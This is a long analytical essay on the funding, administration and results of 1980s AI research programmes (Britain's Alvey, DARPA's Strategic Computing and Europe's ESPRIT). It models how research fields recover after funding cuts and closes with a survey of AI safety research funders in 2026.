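| Part of this from Alvey | None | 1.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 40.2 |
| Physics | 21.9 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Biology | 21.1 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| Chemistry | 19.9 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| Astronomy | 14.9 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 19.0 |

Alvey supplied almost nine-tenths of the growth after 1982-83, partly with money taken from other research councils. The information technology grants grew by an average of 32 per cent a year over the four years. American federal spending on AI grew nearly as fast, by about 27 per cent a year between 1984 and 1988, judging by the National Research Council's totals for those two years.

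Spending lagged far behind allocations. In July 1985 the minister Geoffrey Pattie told Parliament that the government had allocated £133 million to 192 Alvey projects but had paid out only £10 million by the end of June (Hansard, 1985). Yet by March of that year SERC alone had recorded £28 million in Alvey grants. The most likely explanation is that SERC counted grants when it awarded them and that universities then took years to spend the money. If so, the table overstates how quickly research expanded.

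### An office without staff or rules

Some of the delay began with Margaret Thatcher's wish for a very small staff. An official told Keliher that she wanted "one man and a boy" to run the programme. Brian Oakley, its director, persuaded the Department of Industry, the Ministry of Defence and SERC to supply ten people each, and nobody told her. When Oakley moved into Millbank Tower in London on 1 June 1983 with Laurence Clarke and David Thomas, they had no office supplies and no rules for awarding grants or how partners should work together. One participant thought the government should have appointed the director six months earlier.

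Applications arrived faster than the office could handle them. It had so few clerks that senior officials did their own filing and photocopying. Some companies were reluctant to lend staff, and others offered people with the wrong expertise. The office also changed its selection criteria between September 1983 and February 1984, so some applicants had to apply again. In April 1984, a year after the government approved the programme, Kenneth Baker announced the first major contract, for a £3.6 million software engineering project. ESPRIT avoided some of these problems because the Commission used the pilot year to work out its procedures.

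Contracts caused more delay. The partners in each project had to agree on who would own the results and who could sell them, and most companies had little experience of such agreements. Alvey's office would tell a project to start, but it paid nothing until it had a signed agreement, and then covered costs from the start date. Some negotiations lasted for months, and research staff couldn't wait indefinitely for the lawyers to agree.

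The chip projects had an easier time because the Ministry of Defence managed their contracts. Its components directorate had been buying electronic parts since the First World War and knew the companies well. It started paying as soon as a project began, and stopped only if the partners still had no agreement after a year. AI projects had no such office, and SERC administered the university grants from Swindon under its own rules. Its staff sometimes questioned decisions that Alvey's directors had already made. A company with projects in both chips and AI therefore had to follow several sets of procedures.

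### The grant delays of 1985

In 1985 SERC thought it was about to run out of cash for the year and held back Alvey grants to universities. It had stopped releasing money when its spending reached the level in a computer forecast. Joint projects stalled because the academic partners had no funds, and researchers complained loudly at the Alvey conference in July. By the end of the year SERC had a large underspend.

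SERC had made both mistakes because it didn't know how much money the universities were using. They spent first and billed SERC later, and SERC had to chase them for the bills. The Department of Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Defence ended the immediate shortage by transferring money to SERC, and these transfers may have added to the surplus a few months later.

The delays affected at most 29 of the 192 projects, or 15 per cent. Pattie listed 17 that had waited more than three months for a full offer of money, nine more than six months and three more than a year, and some projects may be counted more than once. SERC's cash problem therefore can't explain why the programme had spent so little of its allocation. Pattie added that some projects, including ones with a funding offer, were still waiting for their partners to sign an agreement. Others had probably just begun, and a project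 meant to last several years spends little in its first months.

### Too few people

SERC could not find an academic to direct the IKBS programme. One of its officers told Keliher that it had approached many prominent researchers and none wanted to give up research for a management job. SERC also tried to bring someone back from the United States, but it couldn't match American salaries and the people it approached did not want to come. David Thomas took the post temporarily but held it for almost three and a half years. He could at least call on about forty technical staff at SERC.

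This failure concerned a single management post, and Britain was more successful at attracting researchers. An Alvey official told Keliher that several very good specialists in computer vision had returned from the United States. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* also reported that the programme had won praise for bringing top scientists back to Britain. The returning researchers helped, but neither source gives numbers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shortage they filled.

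Small projects were especially vulnerable to losing staff. Cambridge and the company High Level Hardware were adapting the company's Orion computer to make logical inferences quickly. The project was to cost almost £130,000, of which SERC would pay £97,000. Nine months after it began, the research assistant and the assistant writing the machine's lowest-level instructions both left. The partners had the money but could no longer do the work, so the project ended.

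The £20 million the Alvey Committee had planned for education does not appear in Keliher's spending totals. When the government announced the programme in April 1983, John Garrett, who spoke for the opposition on industry, called for more university posts and student places in information technology. Instead, most of the money went to research projects, which increased the demand for trained people much faster than the supply.

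The main training scheme for AI was the six-month "journeyman" placement, which prepared company employees to apply AI at their own firms. But the placements were too short to prepare someone to lead a research group, and they took up the time of experienced staff already in demand for research.

### Companies that could not keep up

Joint projects were hard to put together because industry lacked AI research. Universities could produce results, but a company without AI staff would struggle to judge them or turn them into a product. The lack of research in industry had worried Oakley in November 1984, when he guessed that IKBS had committed 40 to 50 per cent of its money but called the work "very scrappy".

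Firms also had to raise half the cost themselves, and could not use a public grant if they failed to do so. In 1987 Plessey gave up leadership of the £7.5 million dictation project. It had received £700,000 in grants over three years, but said it could not raise the money to continue. It also blamed its weak marketing skills and the lack of a powerful enough computer. More than half of the planned time had passed, but the project had spent less than a fifth of its budget.

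These problems slowed the growth of British AI but did not prevent it. Arnold (1989), a consultant who was also a visiting fellow in science policy at Sussex, judged that the IKBS programme had strengthened the academic research community and begun to build AI skills in industry.

### Administrative problems at DARPA

DARPA started with larger AI laboratories, but the leadership of its computing office changed often during the Strategic Computing programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Robert Kahn left in September 1985, about two years into the programme, after running the office for six years. Three permanent directors and one acting director followed him by June 1991. During this time, DARPA renamed the office and then divided its work between two new ones. Each change could bring different priorities, and researchers had to explain their work to a new director.

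Roland and Shiman also experienced DARPA's contracting themselves when the agency hired them in the early 1990s to write the programme's history. Settling the terms took eight months, and the paperwork passed from DARPA through a naval centre and a private contractor to their university. Much of the delay came from a dispute over who would control the book's conclusions, so it is a poor guide to how long AI laboratories waited. But they wrote that it gave them a "painful empathy" for the computer researchers they were studying. They thought DARPA kept its own staff small by leaving much of the administration to other organisations. Alvey's small office had similarly depended on SERC and the Ministry of Defence.

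### Research on funding surges

Most research and development money goes on salaries, and the number of qualified people changes slowly, so some of any funding increase goes into higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied this effect by using American survey data to compare government research spending with scientists' pay. If an agency spends its whole budget on salaries, for example, a 20 per cent budget increase buys only about 14 per cent more research time when pay rises by 5 per cent.

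Goolsbee estimated that studies which ignored this effect on pay might overstate the benefits of government research spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Pay rose most in fields connected with defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on his findings, adds that pay did not rise similarly for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. This supports his explanation, because a general increase in engineers' pay would have reached them too. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay more for the same staff, so they may do less research.

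This effect was probably weaker in British universities, which paid staff on national scales. A shortage there was more likely to lead to unfilled posts and early departures, as happened in the search for an IKBS director and on the Orion project.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, made the related criticism that American policy had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train enough of them. He thought the way higher education was organised limited how far the supply could grow. Alvey's lack of an education budget fits this pattern, although better training would have helped little in the first few years of such a short programme.

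The best-documented funding surge was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Its annual budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculated that this was an increase of 66 per cent after allowing for the rising cost of biomedical research. The budget then stopped keeping up with costs, and by 2007 it had lost 11 per cent of its buying power.

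During the growth years, American biomedical laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts), but the number of principal investigators, who hold the grants and run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained outside the United States. The field could therefore fill junior posts quickly by recruiting from other countries, but it created few senior posts for them to move into.

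When growth stopped, the larger workforce had to compete for fewer grants. Among researchers who had never held a main NIH grant, the success rate of applications fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006. Scientists responded by applying more often, and the average number of submissions for each new project that won funding rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. They spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review other people's.

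Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money had increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. They did not conclude that the money had achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it, and counting papers does not measure their quality.

Their explanation is that disruption grows faster than the size of the expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. They therefore recommended raising budgets gradually to a level the government could sustain. They also suggested adding a small amount to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when growth slowed, but they had too little evidence to tell how well this would work. When an older and a younger scientist had equally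 good proposals, they preferred to fund the younger one, who would have more years to use what they learned from the project.

This advice is harder to follow when political support may not last. Alarm about Japan gave British AI researchers a brief chance to get money, and they might have received much less if they had asked for a slow increase. A government willing to commit a large sum only once could still spread the payments over more years.

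### How long it takes to train a new generation

Freeman and Van Reenen calculated the number of researchers in a field by taking last year's number, subtracting those who left and adding those who finished training. A simple model can extend this by making the number of new researchers depend on how many people are available to train them:

S(t) = 0.95 S(t − 1) + 0.2 S(t − 4)

S(t) is the number of supervisors in year t, meaning people who can run a research group and train others to do so. The term 0.95 S(t − 1) is the number remaining from the year before, after 5 per cent have retired or left the field. The term 0.2 S(t − 4) is the number of new supervisors, who started training four years earlier. The factor of 0.2 means each supervisor starts training one future supervisor every five years. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of AI in the 1980s.

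After the first few years, the model's growth rate becomes steady. If the number of supervisors grows by a factor of x each year, the formula becomes x⁴ = 0.95x³ + 0.2. Setting x to 1.10 makes both sides about 1.464, so the field grows by 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a field that has shrunk to a quarter of its former size takes between 14 and 15 years to recover.

The result also depends on what happened during the lean years. Every case in the table starts with 25 supervisors in a field that once had 100. In the first case, they kept training students, who can take up posts as soon as money returns. In the second, they stopped, so it takes more than four years for anyone new to be ready. The third case is like the first, except that three experienced people a year also join from other fields and can supervise immediately.

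| Years after funding returns | Training continued | Training stopped | Training continued, plus three recruits a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 39 | 20 | 50 |
| 8 | 57 | 33 | 83 |
| 10 | 69 | 40 | 104 |
| 14 | 101 | 58 | Above 100 |
| 20 | Above 100 | 103 | Above 100 |

Stopping training delays recovery by about six years, from year 14 to year 20. If 10 per cent of supervisors leave each year instead of 5 per cent, long-run growth falls to about 6.5 per cent and a fourfold increase takes around 22 years.

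Even in the first case, the number of supervisors rises by only 56 per cent in four years, while SERC tripled its information technology grants over an equal period. If the number of supervisors in British computing had grown at the model's rate, each would have had almost twice as much grant money. They could have spent it on equipment or more assistants, as the biomedical laboratories did, but they would also have had more people to manage.

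In the model, recruits from other fields shorten the recovery to ten years because they are already trained in research. Alvey used this shortcut to some extent when it spent IKBS money on new kinds of computer. Research groups already working on that subject could start quickly, but many of their members were computer designers rather than AI specialists. The model also makes recruitment look easier than it is, since newcomers may need a year or two to learn the subject before supervising anyone, and the fields they leave lose supervisors.

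## What the programmes achieved and why the money stopped

A student who began a doctorate when the first Alvey projects started in 1984 would have finished around the time the programme's funding ended. By then the British government had decided against a full successor, although the final evaluation of Alvey was still three years away.

### How well Alvey did

The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) and SERC commissioned researchers at the universities of Manchester and Sussex to evaluate the programme. They worked from 1983 to 1990, and their final report was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991). They followed the projects as they happened, so they did not have to rely on people's memories. But they finished before long-term research could have led to many products.

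Georghiou, one of the Manchester evaluators, summarised their findings in 2018. The projects had largely met their technical aims, and the programme had built a large community of researchers and a working model of cooperation between companies and universities. The overall verdict was still downbeat, because Alvey was meant to make British industry more competitive and the country's leading firms were losing ground. A series of mergers and takeovers did little to halt the decline of GEC and Plessey.

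The findings on AI were similar. Academic research had become stronger and companies had gained new skills, but few firms were willing or able to turn the results into products. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners. One project lost time because its contract required British computers. Someone compared these to a Trabant and the American alternative to a Ferrari.

Patriotic buying also caused wider trouble when Alvey's office bought large numbers of an untried GEC computer, the Series 63. Alvey's director, Brian Oakley, later called this an expensive mistake but gave no estimate of the time or money wasted. According to Ostler, AI researchers suffered more from it than software engineers did.

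Georghiou also credits Alvey with some later benefits. One is its early work on object-oriented programming, a way of building software from self-contained units, which Microsoft was using 25 years later. Another is Racal's project on mobile access to computers, which he calls an important step towards Vodafone, Racal's mobile telephone service. This second claim is doubtful because Vodafone opened in 1985, and Alvey's first major contract, for a different project, dates only from April 1984.

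In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley came to a similar conclusion to the evaluators. He argued that paying for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry, and counted closer collaboration and a pool of skilled technologists among the programme's indirect benefits. Ostler was harsher about the industrial results. He wrote in 1990 that Britain had less of a chip industry than when Alvey began, and that software engineers were no closer to agreeing on methods that industry could adopt. But he accepted that the programme had produced a respectable body of research.

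Alvey therefore did more to revive British AI research than to revive British industry. Oakley and Ostler, who both reached this view, were not neutral, since Oakley had run the programme and Ostler had worked for its successor. But they had no obvious reason to play down the commercial results, and Arnold's assessment of the IKBS work was much the same.

### Whether large firms took over the programme

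Keliher blamed the disappointing results partly on the companies that had received most of the money. Neither the Alvey Committee nor Oakley's office had set firm policy objectives against which to judge the programme. Large companies and technical specialists then wrote strategies that suited themselves. Many of the executives Keliher interviewed said they would join a project only if it served their commercial interests. Most firms chose work for their safest customers, in defence and telecommunications.

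He also found that about 40 per cent of the chip and software engineering projects reported good commercial use of their results within three years. Research that was supposedly far from any product should have taken longer, which suggests that some companies had used the grants to refine technology they already had.

That finding can be right even though the evaluators saw little commercial gain. A company that improves an existing product with public money can report a quick success without becoming any more competitive than it would have been anyway. Bill Fawcett, who directed the chip programme, said that if GEC and Plessey would not have done the work without a grant, then either they or Alvey had got something wrong.

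Keliher's criticism applies less to AI, where academics had more influence on the strategy than companies did. He also completed his study in 1987, when many projects still had years to run, so he had better evidence about who controlled the money than about what it achieved. Even the programme's harshest critics told him that Britain would have been worse off without it.

### Strategic Computing's three demonstrations

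DARPA's programme had more public goals. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Robert Kahn's original plan for a broad research programme was hard to sell in Washington. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, therefore helped to build the proposal around three military applications, which showed politicians what they would be paying for. Cooper also hoped the applications would give the research a clearer direction.

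| Application | What DARPA wanted | What its contractors achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless land vehicle | To follow roads, then avoid obstacles, then find its way across open country | Followed paved roads for up to 4.5 km, avoided some obstacles and made short trips off the road |
| Pilot's assistant | To help a fighter pilot judge threats, plan and monitor the aircraft during combat | Worked in flight simulators but did not enter service in a combat aircraft |
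| Naval battle management | To help commanders track their forces and choose between plans | Supplied working tools to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters |

The driverless vehicle came closest to its early milestones on roads. In public demonstrations it drove at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and it later reached about 20. But shadows and changes in the light could cause errors in its vision system, and driving across open country proved much harder. Because the demonstrations had fixed dates, engineers had to spend time preparing the vehicle for the next one instead of working on the underlying problems. DARPA stopped the demonstrations after 1987 and soon wound up the project.

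The naval system was the most useful of the three, probably because its task was the easiest to define. One of its programs kept track of which ships were ready for duty and suggested replacements when a ship became unavailable. Staff already did this by hand, so they could check the program's suggestions. The driverless vehicle, by contrast, had to interpret scenes that nobody had described to it in advance.

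DARPA had no independent evaluation comparable to Britain's. It commissioned a history from Roland and Shiman, but their contract ended before they had finished. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern called the results mixed and suggested that it had been too early for many of the programme's goals. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy, describes the programme's "eventual collapse". That is a fair description of what happened to DARPA's plan to combine new chips, computers and AI programs in a single effort, but it is too strong for the programme as a whole, which produced working naval software and helped make parallel computers practical.

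### ESPRIT's official assessments

ESPRIT had the most frequent reviews. According to CORDIS's *ESPRIT programme monitoring, assessment and evaluation*, independent experts checked every year whether the programme's aims, priorities and budget still made sense, and carried out a broader assessment every five years. The first review board, in 1985, found ESPRIT well established and ahead of schedule.

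Some of these reviewers had ties to the programme. CORDIS's *The "Davignon" Report* describes a five-year assessment of all Community research that an independent panel delivered in 1997. The panel praised much of the research but called for a "new leap forward". Its chairman, Étienne Davignon, had brought the electronics companies together to plan ESPRIT when he was a commissioner.

The European Commission also published lists of results. Its progress report for 1991/92, *ESPRIT*, counted more than 225 new results in twelve months. The total shows that researchers were productive, but not how many of the results companies went on to use.

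The European Court of Auditors, which examines the Community's spending, found that ESPRIT had failed to make the electronics industry competitive, Tech Monitor reported. Europe accounted for 34 per cent of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9 per cent. The auditors blamed poor administration and projects planned with little thought for whether anyone would buy the results.

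The second criticism is slightly unfair, because ESPRIT's rules limited it to research that came before product development. But ministers had approved the programme to help European firms compete. Like Alvey, it could satisfy its technical reviewers and still fail to do what governments had funded it to do.

### The Bide committee's request

Alvey's office had committed 90 per cent of its £200 million within 21 months, and the rest by February 1987. Keliher was told that it hurried because companies wanted the programme to start quickly and officials feared that the Treasury would take back unspent money. Existing projects would still receive their grants, but no money was left for new ones. The Alvey Committee had thought that IKBS would need ten years, but nobody had planned what would happen after the first five.

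Some academics foresaw the problem, and in April 1985, before the programme was half over, they and some industrialists set up a working party at SERC to discuss a successor. Geoffrey Pattie, who had replaced Kenneth Baker as minister for information technology, suggested at that summer's Alvey conference that industry should take the lead. In February 1986 Sir Austin Bide, chairman of the drug company Glaxo, agreed to head a new committee.

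Bide's committee included both computer makers and organisations that used computers, such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. Ringrose found that officials still played a large part in the result. Several DTI officials, including members of Alvey's own staff, attended and drafted the final report. The committee listed them as "ex-officio" so that the government would not appear to have committed itself. Bide told Ringrose that people had settled on the kind of programme they wanted before he started.

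In November 1986 the committee asked for about £1 billion over five years, of which the government would pay £425 million. Just over half of the total was for research, including AI, and the rest was to help companies and other users apply the results. The committee also wanted the new programme to manage Britain's part in ESPRIT and pay the £135 million British contribution. It argued that without domestic research, British companies would be less attractive partners for other Europeans.

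Pattie welcomed the report but put it aside while he negotiated the Community's research budget. By April 1987 officials had drafted a reply. Two of them told Ringrose that Pattie had approved all the money for applications and a smaller amount for research, and intended to ask Margaret Thatcher to agree after the June election. Thatcher won the election and dismissed Pattie. AI researchers therefore came close to getting a large successor to Alvey, though probably with less research money than they had asked for.

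### The change of policy in 1988

The new trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, was a businessman who wanted the government to do less for companies. He also thought British research should make more use of European programmes. He did not answer Bide's committee for several months. In November the minister John Butcher was still telling Parliament that the department was considering the recommendations (Hansard, 1987).

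Lord Young announced his decision in January 1988 in a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy. Companies would have to pay for more of their own research and seek any help they needed from the Community. The DTI would provide £29 million over three years and SERC £55 million for a national programme in information technology.

| Programme | Length | Public money (£ million) | Average per year (£ million) |
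|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alvey | 5 years | 200 | 40 |
| Bide committee's request | 5 years | 425 | 85 |
| Programme approved in 1988 | 3 years | 84 | 28 |

The committee's figure appears to include the British contribution to ESPRIT. Excluding that contribution, the committee had asked for £58 million a year, about twice what ministers approved.

The table shows a fall of 30 per cent from Alvey's yearly average, before adjusting for inflation. Ostler put the main part of the new programme at less than £60 million, which would make the fall more than half. He also wrote that the government had cut off 90 per cent of the money for joint research within Britain, which neither comparison supports. But the drop from Alvey's busiest years must have been steeper than the drop from its average, and the new programme set stricter limits on what it paid companies, few of which applied.

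A Treasury rule strengthened the case for relying on ESPRIT. If Community research spending rose above its 1984 level, the department responsible had to pay Britain's share of the increase from its budget for national programmes, so the DTI had less money for research at home when ESPRIT grew. Under this rule, the DTI expected to contribute £200 million to ESPRIT's second phase, as much as the government had given to the whole of Alvey. Alastair Macdonald, a senior DTI official, summed up ministers' attitude as "IT has had its turn". The Ministry of Defence had also decided to concentrate on military research.

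Ministers made the decision before the reports criticising Alvey's management came out. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) appeared in March, two months after the White Paper. It criticised the programme's financial management and weak monitoring, as did a parliamentary committee, and these reports made officials more cautious afterwards. John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, is more likely to have influenced the decision. He had worked for IBM and thought that research so far from the market was an ineffective way to help industry.

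Timothy Walker, who took over Alvey's office in November 1987, later defended the decision by arguing that if Alvey had reduced the barriers to collaboration, it had done its job, and if it had not, trying again would not help. This makes sense if the barriers were mainly attitudes. But even research groups that work well with their partners need money for salaries and equipment. Ostler thought it was naive to build up a research community for five years and then expect companies to replace most of the money.

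The remaining programme was small and had to fit around ESPRIT. Officials found out what the Commission planned to fund and looked for subjects it had missed. One of them, John Thynne, wanted to support "clouds on the horizon", meaning research that Europe would need later and in which Britain could gain an early lead. His examples included neural networks, which had no research club under Alvey.

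### DARPA's turn away from AI

The decisive change at DARPA came in 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took charge of the computing office. He thought DARPA had too little money to keep every field moving and should choose technologies that were already gaining momentum. He did not think AI was one of them, and he considered expert systems clever programming with little new science. He cut AI's part of Strategic Computing and gave more weight to parallel computers.

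Market trends seemed to support Schwartz's view. Companies that sold special computers for Lisp, the main American AI programming language, were losing customers to makers of cheaper general-purpose machines. His view also mattered more than it would have elsewhere in government, because DARPA was AI's main federal sponsor. Unlike Lighthill, who had needed a research council to act on his doubts, Schwartz controlled a budget himself.

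American AI was still better funded after the cuts than it had been before Strategic Computing. Federal spending on the field was far higher in 1988, the year after Schwartz arrived, than in 1984. Researchers who depended on DARPA for work on expert systems or general reasoning were at greater risk of losing funding than those in speech recognition, where the agency continued to fund research and test the results.

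At the same time, scientists and politicians were calling for a national effort in high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for problems such as weather forecasting and aircraft design. Congress passed a law to support it in 1991. DARPA's parallel computers suited this effort well, but its AI research played a much smaller part. By 1993 Strategic Computing no longer existed as a separate programme, but much of its computer research continued as part of the new effort. American computer designers therefore kept their funding when machine intelligence, the original reason for it, lost its appeal.

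### Why ESPRIT lasted longer

ESPRIT also nearly had a break in funding. Its second phase depended on the Framework Programme, the multi-year plan that set the budget for all Community research. In April 1986 the Commission asked for 10.3 billion ECU, and Britain, France and Germany refused. By March 1987 France and Germany had accepted a much smaller budget, which only Britain still opposed. Ringrose reports that Thatcher gave Pattie almost no room to negotiate.

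The new British ministers reached a deal in July, after a further cut of 417 million ECU. By then many ESPRIT research teams had broken up or were idle for lack of money. The second phase began in 1988 with 1.6 billion ECU instead of the 2.2 billion the Commission had first proposed.

But the shared budget also protected ESPRIT. A government could not easily block it without holding up the Community's other research, which angered its partners and hurt its own scientists. Once all the governments agreed, the money was fixed for several years. No single minister could end ESPRIT the way a new minister in Britain could end the Alvey approach, by leaving a report unanswered and then approving a smaller programme.

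The Commission also had a permanent staff whose work included planning the next phase. By April 1991 it had allocated all the money for the second phase, and in July the Council approved a third phase with about 1.4 billion ECU, to run until the end of 1995. Large companies continued to benefit from ESPRIT and had reason to support it. Ostler thought it served the big electronics firms too well, but he did not think it had raised false hopes among researchers, as Alvey had.

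Even a long-lasting programme did not guarantee funding for any one group. CORDIS's *ESPRIT Report 1993/94* records that a call in April 1993 attracted 1,277 proposals, of which the Commission chose 202, or about 16 per cent. After its third phase, ESPRIT had only one more before the Community replaced it with a broader information technology programme at the end of the decade.

### What outlived the money

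Alvey created few permanent posts because SERC's grants paid assistants only for the length of a project. The people it trained could continue their work only if they found other grants or moved into industry.

Many British researchers turned to ESPRIT. By November 1988, 128 British organisations had contracts in its second phase, and 68 of them had not taken part before. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that British researchers worked on more than 70 per cent of the second-phase projects and received nearly 18 per cent of the money. Alvey had given many of them experience of joint research, but they also had few other places to apply for funding, and the DTI was helping them find partners and prepare proposals.

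The older university groups lasted better than organisations created during the boom. AI research continued at Edinburgh, Imperial, Sussex, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence remained separate until 1998, when it became part of a larger school of informatics. In 1994, Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy and the Turing Institute closed. ICOT shut soon afterwards. The universities had students and regular income from teaching, whereas the newer organisations depended on a few sponsors or on selling their work.

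Software survived when people outside the original project could use it, as they could with Sussex's POPLOG but with few of ICOT's programs. At Carnegie Mellon, DARPA's renewed support for speech research led to Sphinx, a system that could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Researchers there kept developing it for many years. In 1991 American military planners used DART, a program from a related DARPA effort, to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War.

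Participants in Alvey praised the habit of collaboration more than any other legacy of the programme. Almost 200 of its 313 projects joined companies with universities, and only three of the 61 people Keliher interviewed criticised working together. Participants got to know one another mainly through the projects themselves and at clubs and conferences, rather than through the electronic mail system that Alvey had set up to connect them. Only about 600 of nearly 2,000 participants registered for the system, and they sent about 40 messages a day.

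In Europe, joint projects became part of the funding system. Georghiou traces those in later Framework Programmes, including Horizon 2020, back to ESPRIT. This gave researchers and companies a continuing reason to work together, although Ostler saw no evidence that collaboration under Alvey had led British firms to adopt new technology faster.

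## Who pays for AI safety research in 2026 and what a downturn would remove

The largest funder of AI safety research expects to commit almost three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, and voters and politicians are more worried about AI than they were a year ago. The field is not in a winter, but anyone planning for one needs to know how much of it would remain if that interest fell.

*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes polling from the autumn of 2026 in which 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI had gained as much importance for voters in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a new US government body, the Super Intelligence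 Force, commissioned a report on AI risks in October, and campaign groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of election money. Their main opponent, which had started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter.

The field was very small until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The 2019 figure covers only donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it will do the most good. By rough estimates, the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, when about 600 of them did technical research.

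### Philanthropic funders

The table uses figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. Many of the sums are estimates. The staff column covers people who work on AI safety grants, including a share of support staff.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff | Source of the money |
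|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | A Swiss non-profit that also makes investments |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 12 | More than a dozen donors, none of them AI companies |
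| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | 6 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 | |

The true total for 2026 is probably lower. Some money is counted twice because these organisations also fund one another. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the safety grants it was finalising in June.

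Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for more than half of the expected money. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group.

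Most of this funding depends on Moskovitz and Tuna, a married couple who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that other donors had provided more than $200 million of that year's total for all causes. Manifund puts that total at over $1 billion. The other donors matter partly because Coefficient sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund.

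The couple's wealth is also tied to AI. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that they have donated up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to a non-profit vehicle. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion. If the valuation fell by 80 per cent, it would be worth at most $1.5 billion. Good Ventures had $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, which doesn't list Anthropic by name. The Protos article covers an alleged conflict of interest that Protos had not checked, but these figures don't depend on the allegation.

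The OpenAI Foundation is even more exposed, because its wealth is largely shares in one AI company. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers defence against biological and computer attacks and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the $250 million would pay for AI safety research. It has publicly named three staff for the programme.

Schmidt Sciences depends less directly on AI companies, but its AI safety programme is small. It gave a little over $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. It held three calls for proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by November. The programme's head left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and the Schmidt Sciences website did not name a successor.

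AI safety funding is less diverse than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also gives through Lightcone Commons. If he stopped giving, at least three of the funders in the table would lose money. Donors to Lightcone Commons also commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time.

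Two funders offer some protection against a downturn. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates it. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new safety fund, one of the four smaller funders in the table. If spread over seven years, his commitment would last longer than the five-year Alvey Programme.

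### AI companies and their employees

AI companies employ their own safety researchers, but their spending on this work is hard to estimate because testing a model or training it to refuse dangerous requests is partly safety research and partly product development. The money comes from the companies' revenue and investors, and no grant agreement fixes how long it will last. Managers can move researchers to other work whenever priorities change.

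A company can also lose safety staff while business is good. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned in protest at its approach to safety. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major models.

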